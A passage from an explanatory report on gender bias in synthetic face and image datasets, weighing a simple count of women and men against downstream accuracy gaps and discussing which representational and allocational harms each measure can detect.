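| Agreement | Huber and colleagues, SFace | More men than in the real set | 2.71 points, against 1.93 with real faces | Excess gap within measurement error |

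The evidence that a count can be skewed without a wider gap is the weakest, because it comes from one experiment. The evidence that balancing the count is not enough to close the gap is better, because Basu and colleagues changed the accuracy without changing the numbers of women and men.

The count and the gap agree most clearly in the work of Qraitem and colleagues, who changed the proportions and kept the generator the same. Most of the disagreements appear in studies that varied several things at once or compared a count with a gap from another set of images. The numbers of women and men probably do affect the gap when everything else is equal, but two generators seldom differ only in those numbers.

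### Which harms can each measure detect?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues distinguish between representational harms, which come from misleading or demeaning portrayals, and allocational harms, which they associate with systems that perform worse for some groups. A count can detect one kind of representational harm, the underrepresentation of women. Lyu and colleagues cite a Bloomberg investigation in which women made up about 3% of Stable Diffusion's images of judges, although 34% of US judges are women. People who see those images may get a false idea of who can be a judge, even if no one trains a model on the images.

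A count of women and men misses what Smith and colleagues call stereotyping bias, in which the images link a group to particular roles, clothes or settings. Finding it requires labelling those details too.

The downstream gap can reveal that a photo-search tool fails more often for women, even if women appear in half of its training images. But it can miss demeaning images. Suppose a generator sexualised every woman but made her face realistic and consistent. A face verification model might learn well from those images and show no gap, even though they would be harmful to publish.

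The downstream gap is also specific to one use of the images. In a list of ways to judge synthetic data, van Breugel and van der Schaar point out that testing a downstream model requires knowing the user's task and model, which a dataset's publisher usually doesn't know. The publisher can at least count the women and men before release.
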